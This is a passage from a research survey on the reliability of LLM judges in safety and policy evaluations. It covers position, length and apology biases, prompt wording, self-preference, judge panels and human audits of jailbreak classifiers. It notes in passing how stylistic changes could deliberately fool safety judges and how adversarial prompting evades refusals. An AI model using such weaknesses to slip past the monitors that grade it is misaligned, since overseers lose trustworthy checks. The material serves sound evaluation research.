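Zhang and colleagues examined cases where the judges disagreed and attributed most of the disagreements to the specification. In one case, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model writes a detailed outline that omits both. o3 passed the response because it contains no false statements, while Claude failed it because omitting well-established theories conflicts with the principle of factual accuracy. Both readings are defensible because the specification includes accuracy as a principle but doesn't mention omissions.

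Another case may involve some judge error. A user asks for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, and the model replies that it has no access to one but explains a simplified example. o3 classified this as financial advice without the necessary disclaimer, while Claude classified it as educational. OpenAI could clarify whether teaching examples count as advice. If both judges then gave the same verdict, the policy's wording caused the disagreement, but if one kept a verdict that contradicted the clarified rule, that judge made an error. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test, so their explanation of the disagreements rests on their reading of the cases. The requests were also deliberately difficult, and judges would probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

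In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) simplified the judge's task by giving the judge one policy statement at a time, with examples of responses that do and don't comply. They drew 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and wrote 20 test prompts for each statement. Their main measure was how often a developer's model satisfied that developer's own policy, as judged by the same model. The rate was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

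Averaging the verdicts of three companies' judges gave similar scores, so self-preference probably didn't distort the totals much. But similar totals are weak evidence that the judges agreed on individual responses.

In the detailed cases, the judges' verdicts depend heavily on a statement's wording. OpenAI's policy is that refusals should usually be a single sentence and never preachy. In the paper's example, every judge passed GPT-4.1's brief refusal and failed the longer ones from Claude and Gemini.

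A statement about preventing imminent harm worked badly. It tells the model to try to prevent harm in a dangerous situation, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if it is wrong, and to offer only general guidance with a disclaimer. In one example, the judges marked the tested models as non-compliant for giving instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording and the judges' narrow reading of it. The judges arguably applied the statement as written, although CPR might save a life. A developer who saw only the low score would conclude that the models neglect people in danger.

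Alloula and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The judges in their study kept to a familiar standard despite the written rule, while the judges here followed a written rule to a result that few people would want. Reading the judges' explanations revealed this problem, which would not have been visible from the scores alone.

### How much detailed rubrics help

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that combining detailed written definitions of each category with panels of models reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 on real conversations. The models also followed the definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to rely on intuition and to choose one label where several applied. Human labels can therefore reflect the rater's own standard more than the policy.

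The factor of 57 is the largest reduction and isn't typical. Most of the remaining disagreements arose where more than one provision applied or where the definitions didn't specify what to assume about the user's intentions. The paper proposes resolving them by adding specific rulings to the text, as OpenAI could do for the loan example.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with requests that breach research integrity, found that judges can agree closely on a narrower task. Two judges with the same decision rubric agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, a kappa of 0.94. Three people who applied that rubric to 997 responses reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88. Agreement was lowest, both among people and between people and judges, on prompts with a covert framing. The rubric probably explains part of the difference from the 0.42 for OpenAI's Model Spec, but the judges and subject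 matter also differed, and the Model Spec study used requests built around conflicts between values.

Other evidence on rubrics is mixed. Alloula and colleagues cite studies in which evaluation criteria made judges more accurate, and one in which the best judges did better without them. Rubrics may help most when they supply criteria the judge could not otherwise infer reliably, and add little when they repeat criteria it already applies.

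Close agreement between judge models under a detailed rubric doesn't prove that the rubric caused it, because models with similar training might agree without one. A developer can test this by having the judges grade the same responses again, once without the rubric and once with one of its clauses reversed.

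## Experiments that repeat or reword without changing the substance

The policy experiments changed something that should alter a judge's verdicts. In other experiments, researchers change a detail unrelated to the quality being graded, such as the order of two responses or the blank lines between paragraphs, and count how many verdicts change.

The flip rate, or share of verdicts that change, is calculated the same way as steerability, but here a good judge scores near zero. Measuring it requires no human labels, because a judge that gives different verdicts on equivalent items must be wrong about one of them, unless both verdicts are defensible. But the items must be equivalent, which is easy to ensure when swapping the order of two responses and harder when paraphrasing them. As with the trivia judges' errors, changes in opposite directions cancel out in a reported violation rate, while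 changes in one direction shift it.

### Order of presentation

A language model reads its prompt as one sequence, so a judge model may rate a response higher when it comes first than when it comes second, or the reverse. The order probably makes no difference when one response is clearly better, but it can decide a close comparison.

Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first response half of the time, so they measured how far each judge's share of first-response picks was from one half. The distance was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge. Qwen's favoured position therefore won about 69% of the time. If the favoured position wins in both orders on a share $a$ of pairs, and the other position does so on a share $b$, the distance is $(a-b)/2$, ignoring ties. For Qwen,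 $a-b$ is 0.384, so order must have decided at least 38% of its pairs.

A judge with a distance near zero can still be sensitive to order, because it may favour the first response on some pairs and the second on others. GPT-4o-mini's distance was only 0.047, but swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench. Across 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench. These results fit the idea that order matters most when the comparison is hard for the judge.

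The order of responses also affects safety comparisons. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven judges choose the safer response in 2,303 pairs covering misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content. Swapping the order changed one model's win rate over another by 29 points with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, 15 points with GPT-4o and one point with Mistral 8x7b.

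The standard remedy, as in the MT-Bench study, is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which this raised consistency from about 60% to 85%. Researchers usually record a tie when the two verdicts conflict, but ties can lead to contradictions, as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. With GPT-4o as the judge, *TrustJudge* found either this kind of contradiction or a circular preference in 24.3% of groups of five responses.

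*TrustJudge* instead adds up the judge's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.30 in one order, and A 0.35 and B 0.45 in the other. The usual rule records a tie, but the sums favour A by 0.85 to 0.75. This method reduced GPT-4o's contradictions to 6.0%. GPT-4o's agreement with human-checked verdicts rose only from 78.7% to 81.5%, so the method improved consistency much more than accuracy. Some of the contradictions may also have been harmless, since people can fail to notice either of two small differences alone but notice them combined.

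### Length

Norman and colleagues found almost no evidence that judges treat length itself as a sign of quality. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, although studies of 2023 models had reported large effects. A judge may learn this bias when trained on human preferences, because people often prefer fuller answers.

These correlations are suspiciously small. Even if length had no influence, a sample of this size would typically give a correlation of around 0.01 by chance, and 17 of the 21 were below 0.005. Combining the two presentation orders may have cancelled part of the effect. A correlation also can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for better answers that happen to be longer.

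Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant avoided the second problem by having a model lengthen responses without changing their meaning. This changed win rates between models by at most about two points. When judges compared a response with its longer version, most of those that showed a preference chose the shorter one.

Some benchmarks correct for length by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *TrustJudge* compares two versions of a small Llama model trained on different judge scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, their win rates against a reference model were 20.9% and 24.2%. The correction lowered these to 19.1% and 20.5%, which removed more than half of the second version's advantage. The extra length may have made the answers more useful, so the change doesn't prove GPT-4o was biased, but a developer would want to see both pairs of numbers.

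### Apologies and layout

Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge can learn to associate apologies with safety. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the model writes them. The altered version begins, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this," but is no safer because it contains the same tweets.

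The team tested the apology in two ways. In the first, the judge compared each response with a copy of it that had an apology added, and could declare a tie. The net preference is the share of pairs where the judge chose the copy minus the share where it chose the original. In the second, the judge compared responses from two different models after the team added apologies to one model's responses.

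| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in a model's win rate after adding apologies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 points |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

The paper's headline claim that apologies can shift preferences "by up to 98%" comes from the top-left figure, which was measured on pairs that were identical apart from the apology. In such pairs, even a very slight preference is enough to decide the verdict. The last column is closer to normal use. A 15-point shift is much smaller, but it could still reverse the order of two models with similar safety. These judges were all released in 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

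Other additions had less effect. Adding a fake source lowered a model's win rate by up to eight points, and adding a closing offer of further help hardly changed it.

Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal that it relies on wording such as apologies. If 80% of the safe responses in the labelled set contain an apology, a judge that relies only on apologies will match the human labels most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that best matched human labels weren't necessarily the most robust. A developer can test for this by adding apologies to responses that people have labelled unsafe.

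*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), by Feuer and colleagues, had already raised the concern about style for judges in alignment benchmarks. *Know Thy Judge* (2025), by Eiras and colleagues, examined widely used open-source safety judges. It found that small changes in a response's style could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 points, according to Zhang (2026) in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* Someone could exploit this weakness to fool a judge deliberately.

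Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, built a tool that generates such tests automatically. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded altered responses from several benchmarks. The table gives the judges' average agreement with the expected label on two of the benchmarks, HarmBench (harmful requests in general) and FORTRESS (threats to national security and public safety).

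| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicates) | 68% | 83% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indentation | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten so that the correct label is reversed | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. Their HarmBench results fit that conclusion, but it is contradicted by those from FORTRESS. On HarmBench, the judges also did better on paraphrased and lengthened responses than on exact duplicates, which is hard to explain except as noise. Each test used only about ten responses, so one changed verdict could move a judge's score by about ten points. The tool may well be useful with larger samples, but these results don't show which kind of change matters most.

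### Rewording the judge's instructions

Weng and colleagues found that equivalent rewrites of a policy changed some judges' verdicts on AI agents. Zhang measured how rewording a judge's instructions can change a published safety score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, using twelve versions of its instructions. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, but some gave the judge an expert persona and some told it to check each claim separately.

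DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version of the judge prompt. The persona and the claim-by-claim checking explained little of this range. Among three versions that differed only in phrasing, the rate still varied by up to 20 percentage points. One phrasing was always the strictest. Its version with a persona described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a more lenient one used "senior AI safety evaluator". The persona wording can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding phrasing was also the strictest among the versions without a persona.

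Most of the variation came from copyright requests. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological threats and 3.5 for cybercrime. Averaged over the six models, the total rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could account for about 10 points of that 11.9-point range. This makes the result less alarming for the most dangerous requests, but a developer who publishes only the total is still reporting a figure that can change this much with the version used.

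The order of the models was more stable. DeepSeek V3 nearly always ranked as the least safe and MiniMax M2 as the safest, but models in the middle, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often changed places.

Zhang suggests reporting the range of scores across several wordings, which would show how much a score depends on phrasing, but hasn't tested whether this makes benchmarks more useful. The study has no human labels, so it can't establish which wording is best. The strictest one may have found harm that the others missed, or it may have produced more false positives.

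### Translations and paraphrases

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested whether judges give the same verdict when a response appears in another language or style. GPT-4o-mini answered about 350 requests. Most asked for either advice in regulated fields such as finance or automated decisions about people, and the rest concerned violence and similar harms. The team machine-translated the responses into five languages, and six judges graded them on six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and whether the response gave a warning.

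Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same safety label in 87% of comparisons between languages on the regulated topics (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) and in 95% on violence (alpha of 0.80). In one case, Gemini called a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe although it lacked the same warning. The judge appeared better at assessing what a response contained than at noticing what was missing.

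The team also had GPT-4o-mini write ten variations of each response on the regulated topics. Gemini's agreement with itself fell to 78%, but some of the variations changed the meaning. One made an endorsement more enthusiastic, and another made it more tentative. A response that strongly recommends someone for a loan may deserve a different safety verdict from one that recommends them cautiously. The judges ran at their default temperatures, and without repeated runs on identical text, nobody can tell how much of the inconsistency was random.

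GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent judge of safety across languages, at 100%, calling every response on the regulated topics safe in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same English responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The two judges applied different standards, and GPT-4o-mini's consistency doesn't show that its standard is the right one. GPT-4o-mini had also written the responses, so its verdicts may reflect self-preference.

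### The judge's own family

Judges may favour their own model family because they recognise its writing or because familiar text seems better to them. The difficulty, as with G-Eval's higher scores for GPT-3.5's summaries, is that the favoured answers may really be better. Comparing the judge with one from an unrelated family helps to separate the two:

$$\text{lean} = (s_{J,\text{own}} - s_{J,\text{other}}) - (s_{C,\text{own}} - s_{C,\text{other}})$$

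Here $s_{J,\text{own}}$ is judge $J$'s average score for its own family's answers, and $C$ is the control judge. If the family's answers are better, both judges should score them higher, so the difference in quality cancels out. The remainder is the judge's bias towards its own family, assuming that the control has no bias of its own.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They fine-tuned two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from IBM's Granite family, and had five judges grade the models' feedback on 200 held-out scenarios. The judges included one from each of those families, and Gemma 4 as the control.

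The Qwen judge gave the Qwen coach an average correctness score of 0.821 and the Granite coach 0.857. Gemma gave them 0.942 and 0.927. The lean is therefore

$$(0.821 - 0.857) - (0.942 - 0.927) = -0.051$$

The Qwen judge judged its own family more harshly than the control did. The largest positive lean from the same calculation was 0.024, for the Granite judge on faithfulness to the scenario. DeShong and colleagues flagged a judge as biased only if its lean favoured its own family and the 95% interval excluded zero, and no judge met that standard.

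This is reassuring, but the test was probably weak. Claude Sonnet 5 had written the training examples for both coaches, which may have made them sound alike and left little family style to recognise. A sample of 200 scenarios could also miss a small bias. The team also checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5, another judge, favoured coaches trained on more of Claude's text, and again found no bias. Raad and colleagues likewise found little self-preference on human rights questions, while Huang and colleagues' results did not rule out a bias of about four points towards Claude Opus models.

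The usual remedy for self-preference is to choose a judge from a model family that isn't being graded. In the dental study, this would have made little difference to which coach looked better, because the Granite coach led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and criterion. Differences in the judges' strictness mattered much more. The Granite coach's average correctness score was 0.730 with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and 0.950 with the Granite judge. The Granite judge also gave the Qwen coach 0.956, so its high score for the Granite coach doesn't by itself show self-preference.

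### Asking the same question again

Judges can also change their verdict on the same item. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the least random setting, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Some variation remains at temperature 0 because rounding and the way a provider batches requests can affect the output. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons, 3% to 6% of verdicts changed between runs for Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and almost none changed for most other judges.

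Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict. The median question had only 4% to 6% of runs against the majority, but more than a quarter of the questions had over 20%. The study used only 29 questions. The paired responses were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary comparisons would probably be more stable.

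Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses between runs, so the 13.6% may include order effects as well as random variation. The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response, because "A" won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions, but "A" probably meant a fixed response, which may have been better. If "A" had meant whichever response came first, a judge with a firm preference for one response would have picked "A" about half the time, as if choosing at random, yet on many questions the verdict never changed.

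Repeating a judgment and taking a majority vote reduces random variation. In this study, a majority of 11 runs matched the verdict from 50 runs 95% of the time on average. The benefit depends on how evenly a judge is split. If it favours one response in 80% of runs, an 11-run vote will pick that response 99% of the time, but this falls to 75% if the judge favours it in only 60% of runs. Reporting a split that close as a near tie would be more accurate than declaring a winner.

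Asking the question in another format can reveal contradictions that repeated runs miss. *TrustJudge* compared judges' scores from 1 to 5 with their pairwise choices and found that the two conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. These counts include pairs where the judge gave equal scores but preferred one response, which is not always an error, since two essays can both deserve a 4 without being equally good. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as G-Eval does, lowered the rates to 15.8% and 23.2%. The full *TrustJudge* method, which uses a 100-point scale, lowered them only slightly more, to 14.9% and 22.6%.

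None of this helps with an error that a judge repeats every time. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, but it was also the judge most affected by order, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

A judge can also appear stable because it fails to detect flaws. In the dental study, 35 of the Qwen coach's responses ran to the length limit, nearly all of them with repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. Four judges scored these responses much lower for relevance than the coach's other responses, but the Granite judge gave them 0.979, compared with 0.992 for the other responses. Researchers therefore need to pair every test of harmless changes with a test of changes that should alter the verdict.

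### What a panel of judges can fix

A panel combines the verdicts of several judge models, usually by majority vote or averaging. It works best when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time.

Now suppose that all three judges get the same 5% of responses wrong, perhaps because apologies mislead them, and that their other errors are independent. Each judge is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is right only 94% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 95%.

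The same limit applies to average scores. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of an average over $n$ judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of nine judges is only about as good as 1.8 independent ones. A panel's value therefore depends on the error correlation that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* proposes to measure.

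Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that carefully chosen panels agreed better with people and were less affected by apologies and similar additions, but even the best panels remained sensitive to them. Most of their judges were biased in the same direction, so a majority vote would usually keep that bias. Command R had the opposite bias, against apologies, so adding it to a panel could bring the panel's average bias closer to zero. The panel could still be wrong about individual responses.

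Dev and colleagues tested judges on 32 edited transcripts of AI agents and found no benefit from using a panel. The best panel of three was right on 90.6% of them, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. The panel and the two models also had the same rates of false positives and missed violations. The two models may have made the same three mistakes, in which case any panel of three that included both would repeat them. With so few transcripts, the test could also have missed a small benefit.

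Disagreement within a panel can contain useful information that a majority vote discards. In the study of translated responses, the six judges gave the same safety label in 74% of comparisons on the English responses about regulated topics, but their alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. Most of the judges labeled nearly every response safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of them unsafe, so a majority vote would nearly always have gone against Haiku. If giving advice on these topics without a warning breaks the rules of the field, the panel would have outvoted the judge that was most often right.

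## Human audits of judges on red-team outputs and specialist advice

Swapping or rewording responses can show that a judge is unstable, but measuring how often it is wrong requires human labels, and the measured error rate depends on which responses people label. Developers tend to validate a judge on fairly ordinary outputs but may then use it on much stranger ones, such as responses to adversarial prompts, which testers word to get past a model's refusals.

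*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes three differences that could make a validated judge fail. The responses may come from a new model, which phrases its refusals and harmful answers in ways the judge hasn't seen. Adversarial prompting may distort the text, for instance into a garbled reply that agrees to help but contains nothing usable. The harm may also be subtler than in the judge's training examples, as with propaganda, which is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

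### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 100 requests from HarmBench. The requests were sent both unaltered and with several kinds of adversarial prompting. The StrongREJECT judge scored every response, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. Nearly all attempts end in a refusal or an irrelevant answer, so labelling everything would have wasted most of the effort.

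The team labelled 2,370 responses and paid annotators labelled 4,272, on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The team reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

People judged only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses flagged by StrongREJECT to be harmful, so nearly four in five of its flags were false positives. The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts are clear, and it also reports that the lowest scores were the most common.

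Four safety classifiers then judged the responses: Aegis Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. The team compared the classifiers' verdicts with the human labels on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the classifiers' average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

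A judge that gives scores could do badly just because its cut-off for calling a response harmful is in the wrong place. The team checked for this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the kind of prompting, so moving the cut-off would have helped very little.

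The audit also measured how far the four judges agreed with each other. If $p$ is the share of judges that call a response harmful, its Judge Concordance score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. On several requests the average score was close to 1 even though the judges were consistently wrong. People can still use the score to find ambiguous responses without human labels, but it doesn't show that a verdict is right.

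The team collected 971 responses that at most one of the four judges got right and released them as the JudgeStressTest dataset. To check that these responses were hard in general, they left out one judge at a time. When the other three were all wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. If the judges made independent mistakes, its accuracy would have stayed near its usual level, so the drop is direct evidence of the shared errors that limit a panel.

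A second dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. Because the team chose these requests using the accuracy results, some of the gain in accuracy would appear even if the differences between requests were due to chance, although the pattern held across models and kinds of prompting. Leaving out the requests that are hard to judge may also leave out the subtler harms, so a model could look safe on ReliableBench and still write propaganda when asked.

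### How far the coin-flip claim reaches

The paper's main claim is that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial safety evaluations. The labelled responses don't support a claim that broad, because they exclude the easy cases. If a model gives 1,000 responses and 900 are plain refusals, a judge that is right about 99% of the refusals and 55% of the rest is right about 95% of the time overall. An ordinary validation study would find that 95%, but this audit would leave out the refusals and find about 55%.

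The filter also lowers the score of any judge that resembles StrongREJECT. A copy of StrongREJECT would label every response in the balanced set harmful and so score 50%, however accurate it was on the full range of outputs. The four classifiers were trained for the same job as StrongREJECT, so they probably share many of its mistakes.

The audit shows that once StrongREJECT had flagged a response, a verdict from one of the other classifiers added almost no information about whether people would call it harmful. Those classifiers would therefore be of little use for confirming StrongREJECT's flags. The audit excluded refusals, but people could already identify those without a classifier.

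None of the four judges was a frontier general-purpose model. All date from 2024, and the HarmBench classifier is built on Llama 2. The audit therefore doesn't show how well a current frontier model would have judged the same responses.

Human annotators labeled responses by whether the model showed an intent to comply, so malicious code that wouldn't run still counted as harmful. A judge that counts only usable information as harmful would disagree with such labels by design. But the number of false positives is more striking under this rule, because a stricter one that also required accurate content would have left fewer than 1,437 harmful responses.

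### Success rates after removing false positives

Researchers usually count adversarial prompting as successful if the judge flags at least one response to a request as harmful. This favours methods that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, a method that makes 1,000 attempts and gets only harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

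The audit corrected for this by multiplying each method's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful. In one comparison, the method with the highest success rate before the correction had the lowest after it. That method relied on making the most attempts, up to 10,000 per request.

Multiplying by precision makes sense if the test stops at the first flagged response, but it can overcorrect if the test continues. With a precision of 20%, one flagged response has a 20% chance of being a real violation, but ten independent flagged responses have an 89% chance of including at least one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. However, flags on the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, because a judge that misclassifies one response may misclassify the others in the same way.

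The correction can only lower a success rate, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT didn't flag. The audit therefore can't estimate how many violations StrongREJECT missed.

### Audits that found better judges

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on red-team outputs from recent frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two annotators independently labelled a fifth of the sample and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. The evaluator missed 23.6% of the real violations, including a third of those in biology, but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the acceptable responses. On a set with equal numbers of violations and acceptable responses, it would be right about 87% of the time, far above the accuracies in the coin-flip audit.

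Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested the same HarmBench classifier on 400 responses that included refusals, and it classified 88.3% of them correctly. Refusals can't explain the whole difference, because judges also did well on Mu's second set, 330 responses from GPT-4o mini with no refusals. A version of StrongREJECT that prompts a general-purpose model with a rubric reached 93.0% accuracy on that set, compared with 78% for labeling every response a failed attempt. Mu's figures imply that about 81% of its flags were correct, compared with 22% for the fine-tuned version in the coin-flip audit.

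Several things could explain that gap. The two versions differ, and GPT-4o mini probably writes more coherently under adversarial prompting than a one-billion-parameter model. Real violations may also have been much rarer among the raw outputs in the coin-flip audit, and a judge's precision falls as violations become rarer, even if the judge doesn't change.

Deliberately selecting hard cases has a similar effect. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 responses, most chosen because an automated grader had abstained or given inconsistent verdicts over five attempts. On the 341 responses with inconsistent verdicts, the grader's kappa with the annotator was 0.01. The paper states that its figures describe the sample, not the full set of responses.

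*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports the most favourable results. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general-purpose models with up to five prompts each on 534 items in eight categories. GPT-4o with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A judge that called everything a violation would score about 0.67 on balanced data. Several open models with 32 billion or more parameters also did well. When the 12 best models repeated their judgements five times at temperature 0, their verdicts matched at least 95.5% of the time.

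These items were mostly easier to judge. Only 34 came from adversarial prompting. Other categories included personal information, harm to a brand's reputation, whether two short statements mean the same thing, and whether an answer is correct given a reference. One annotator labelled every item using criteria for its category, and each judge's prompt included instructions for that category. In the coin-flip audit, by contrast, fine-tuned classifiers built around different definitions of harm were compared against a rule about intent.

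Biskupski and Kleber also tested specialised models, including Llama Guard 3. On average, all of them did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, and ShieldGemma did about as well as guessing. This agrees with the coin-flip audit, which tested only specialised classifiers. However, these classifiers were not trained to detect some of the categories, such as brand harm, and Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B on four of the six categories it could judge.

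General-purpose models can be worse judges than a specialised classifier. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared judges on 596 human-labelled responses from the HarmBench classifier's own validation set. The classifier caught 97.4% of the violations, although 16.5% of its flags were wrong. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. The set favours the classifier because its developers validated it on these responses, but a judge that catches only 6% of violations would be unusable on any test set.

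| Study | Responses that people labelled | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Flagged by another judge, then balanced | Four safety classifiers | 53% or 57% accuracy on average |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Mostly cases the grader found hard | Automated grader | True-positive rate 69%, kappa 0.01 on the cases where it contradicted itself |
| Mu, first set | Refusals included | HarmBench classifier | 88.3% accuracy |
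| Mu, second set | Refusals excluded | StrongREJECT with a rubric | 93.0% accuracy |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Outputs of recent frontier models | Automated evaluator | True-positive rate 76.4%, true-negative rate 97.7% |
| Gao | HarmBench validation set | HarmBench classifier | True-positive rate 97.4% |
| Gao | HarmBench validation set | Three general chat models | True-positive rate 6% to 65% |
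| Biskupski and Kleber | Eight balanced sets, few from adversarial prompting | GPT-4o, best prompt | F1 of 0.96 |

Three of these studies evaluate the HarmBench classifier, with results ranging from worse than guessing to very good. Since the classifier is the same, most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the responses and the labelling rules. Determining how much the choice of judge matters would require running current frontier models on the coin-flip audit's labelled responses.

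Some frontier models may refuse to act as judges. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked the material, and Mu used an uncensored Qwen model to avoid refusals.

### Dietitians, psychologists and lay raters

Specialist advice is difficult for a judge in another way. The text is fluent and the request is innocent, but recognising a bad answer takes training most people don't have. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert compared GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The team then put the questions to ten lay raters per field.

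| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with lay raters, told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so GPT-4's agreement with the experts was not far above chance. It agreed with lay raters more often than the experts agreed with each other. A developer who validated this judge with crowdworkers would have concluded that it was ready for use.

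The explanations suggest why the experts differed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often missed such problems and repeated details from the answers instead. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried about overwhelming the reader. Another psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because a longer one might alarm someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

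Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 resembles lay raters because developers train such models mostly on lay people's preferences. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 and the lay raters both usually chose the answer from the stronger of the two models because it was fuller. They would then agree without sharing any view of nutrition or therapy.

The differences are also less certain than they look. GPT-4's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once, so the four-point gain from the expert persona may reflect a single question. The paper reports that GPT-4's agreement with lay raters and with experts differed significantly ($p < 0.0001$). With only 25 questions, a difference between 80% and 64% would not produce a p-value nearly that small, so the test probably counted each rater's answers as separate evidence. GPT-4 is also an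 old judge by now, and newer ones may know more about both fields.

### Newer comparisons with clinicians

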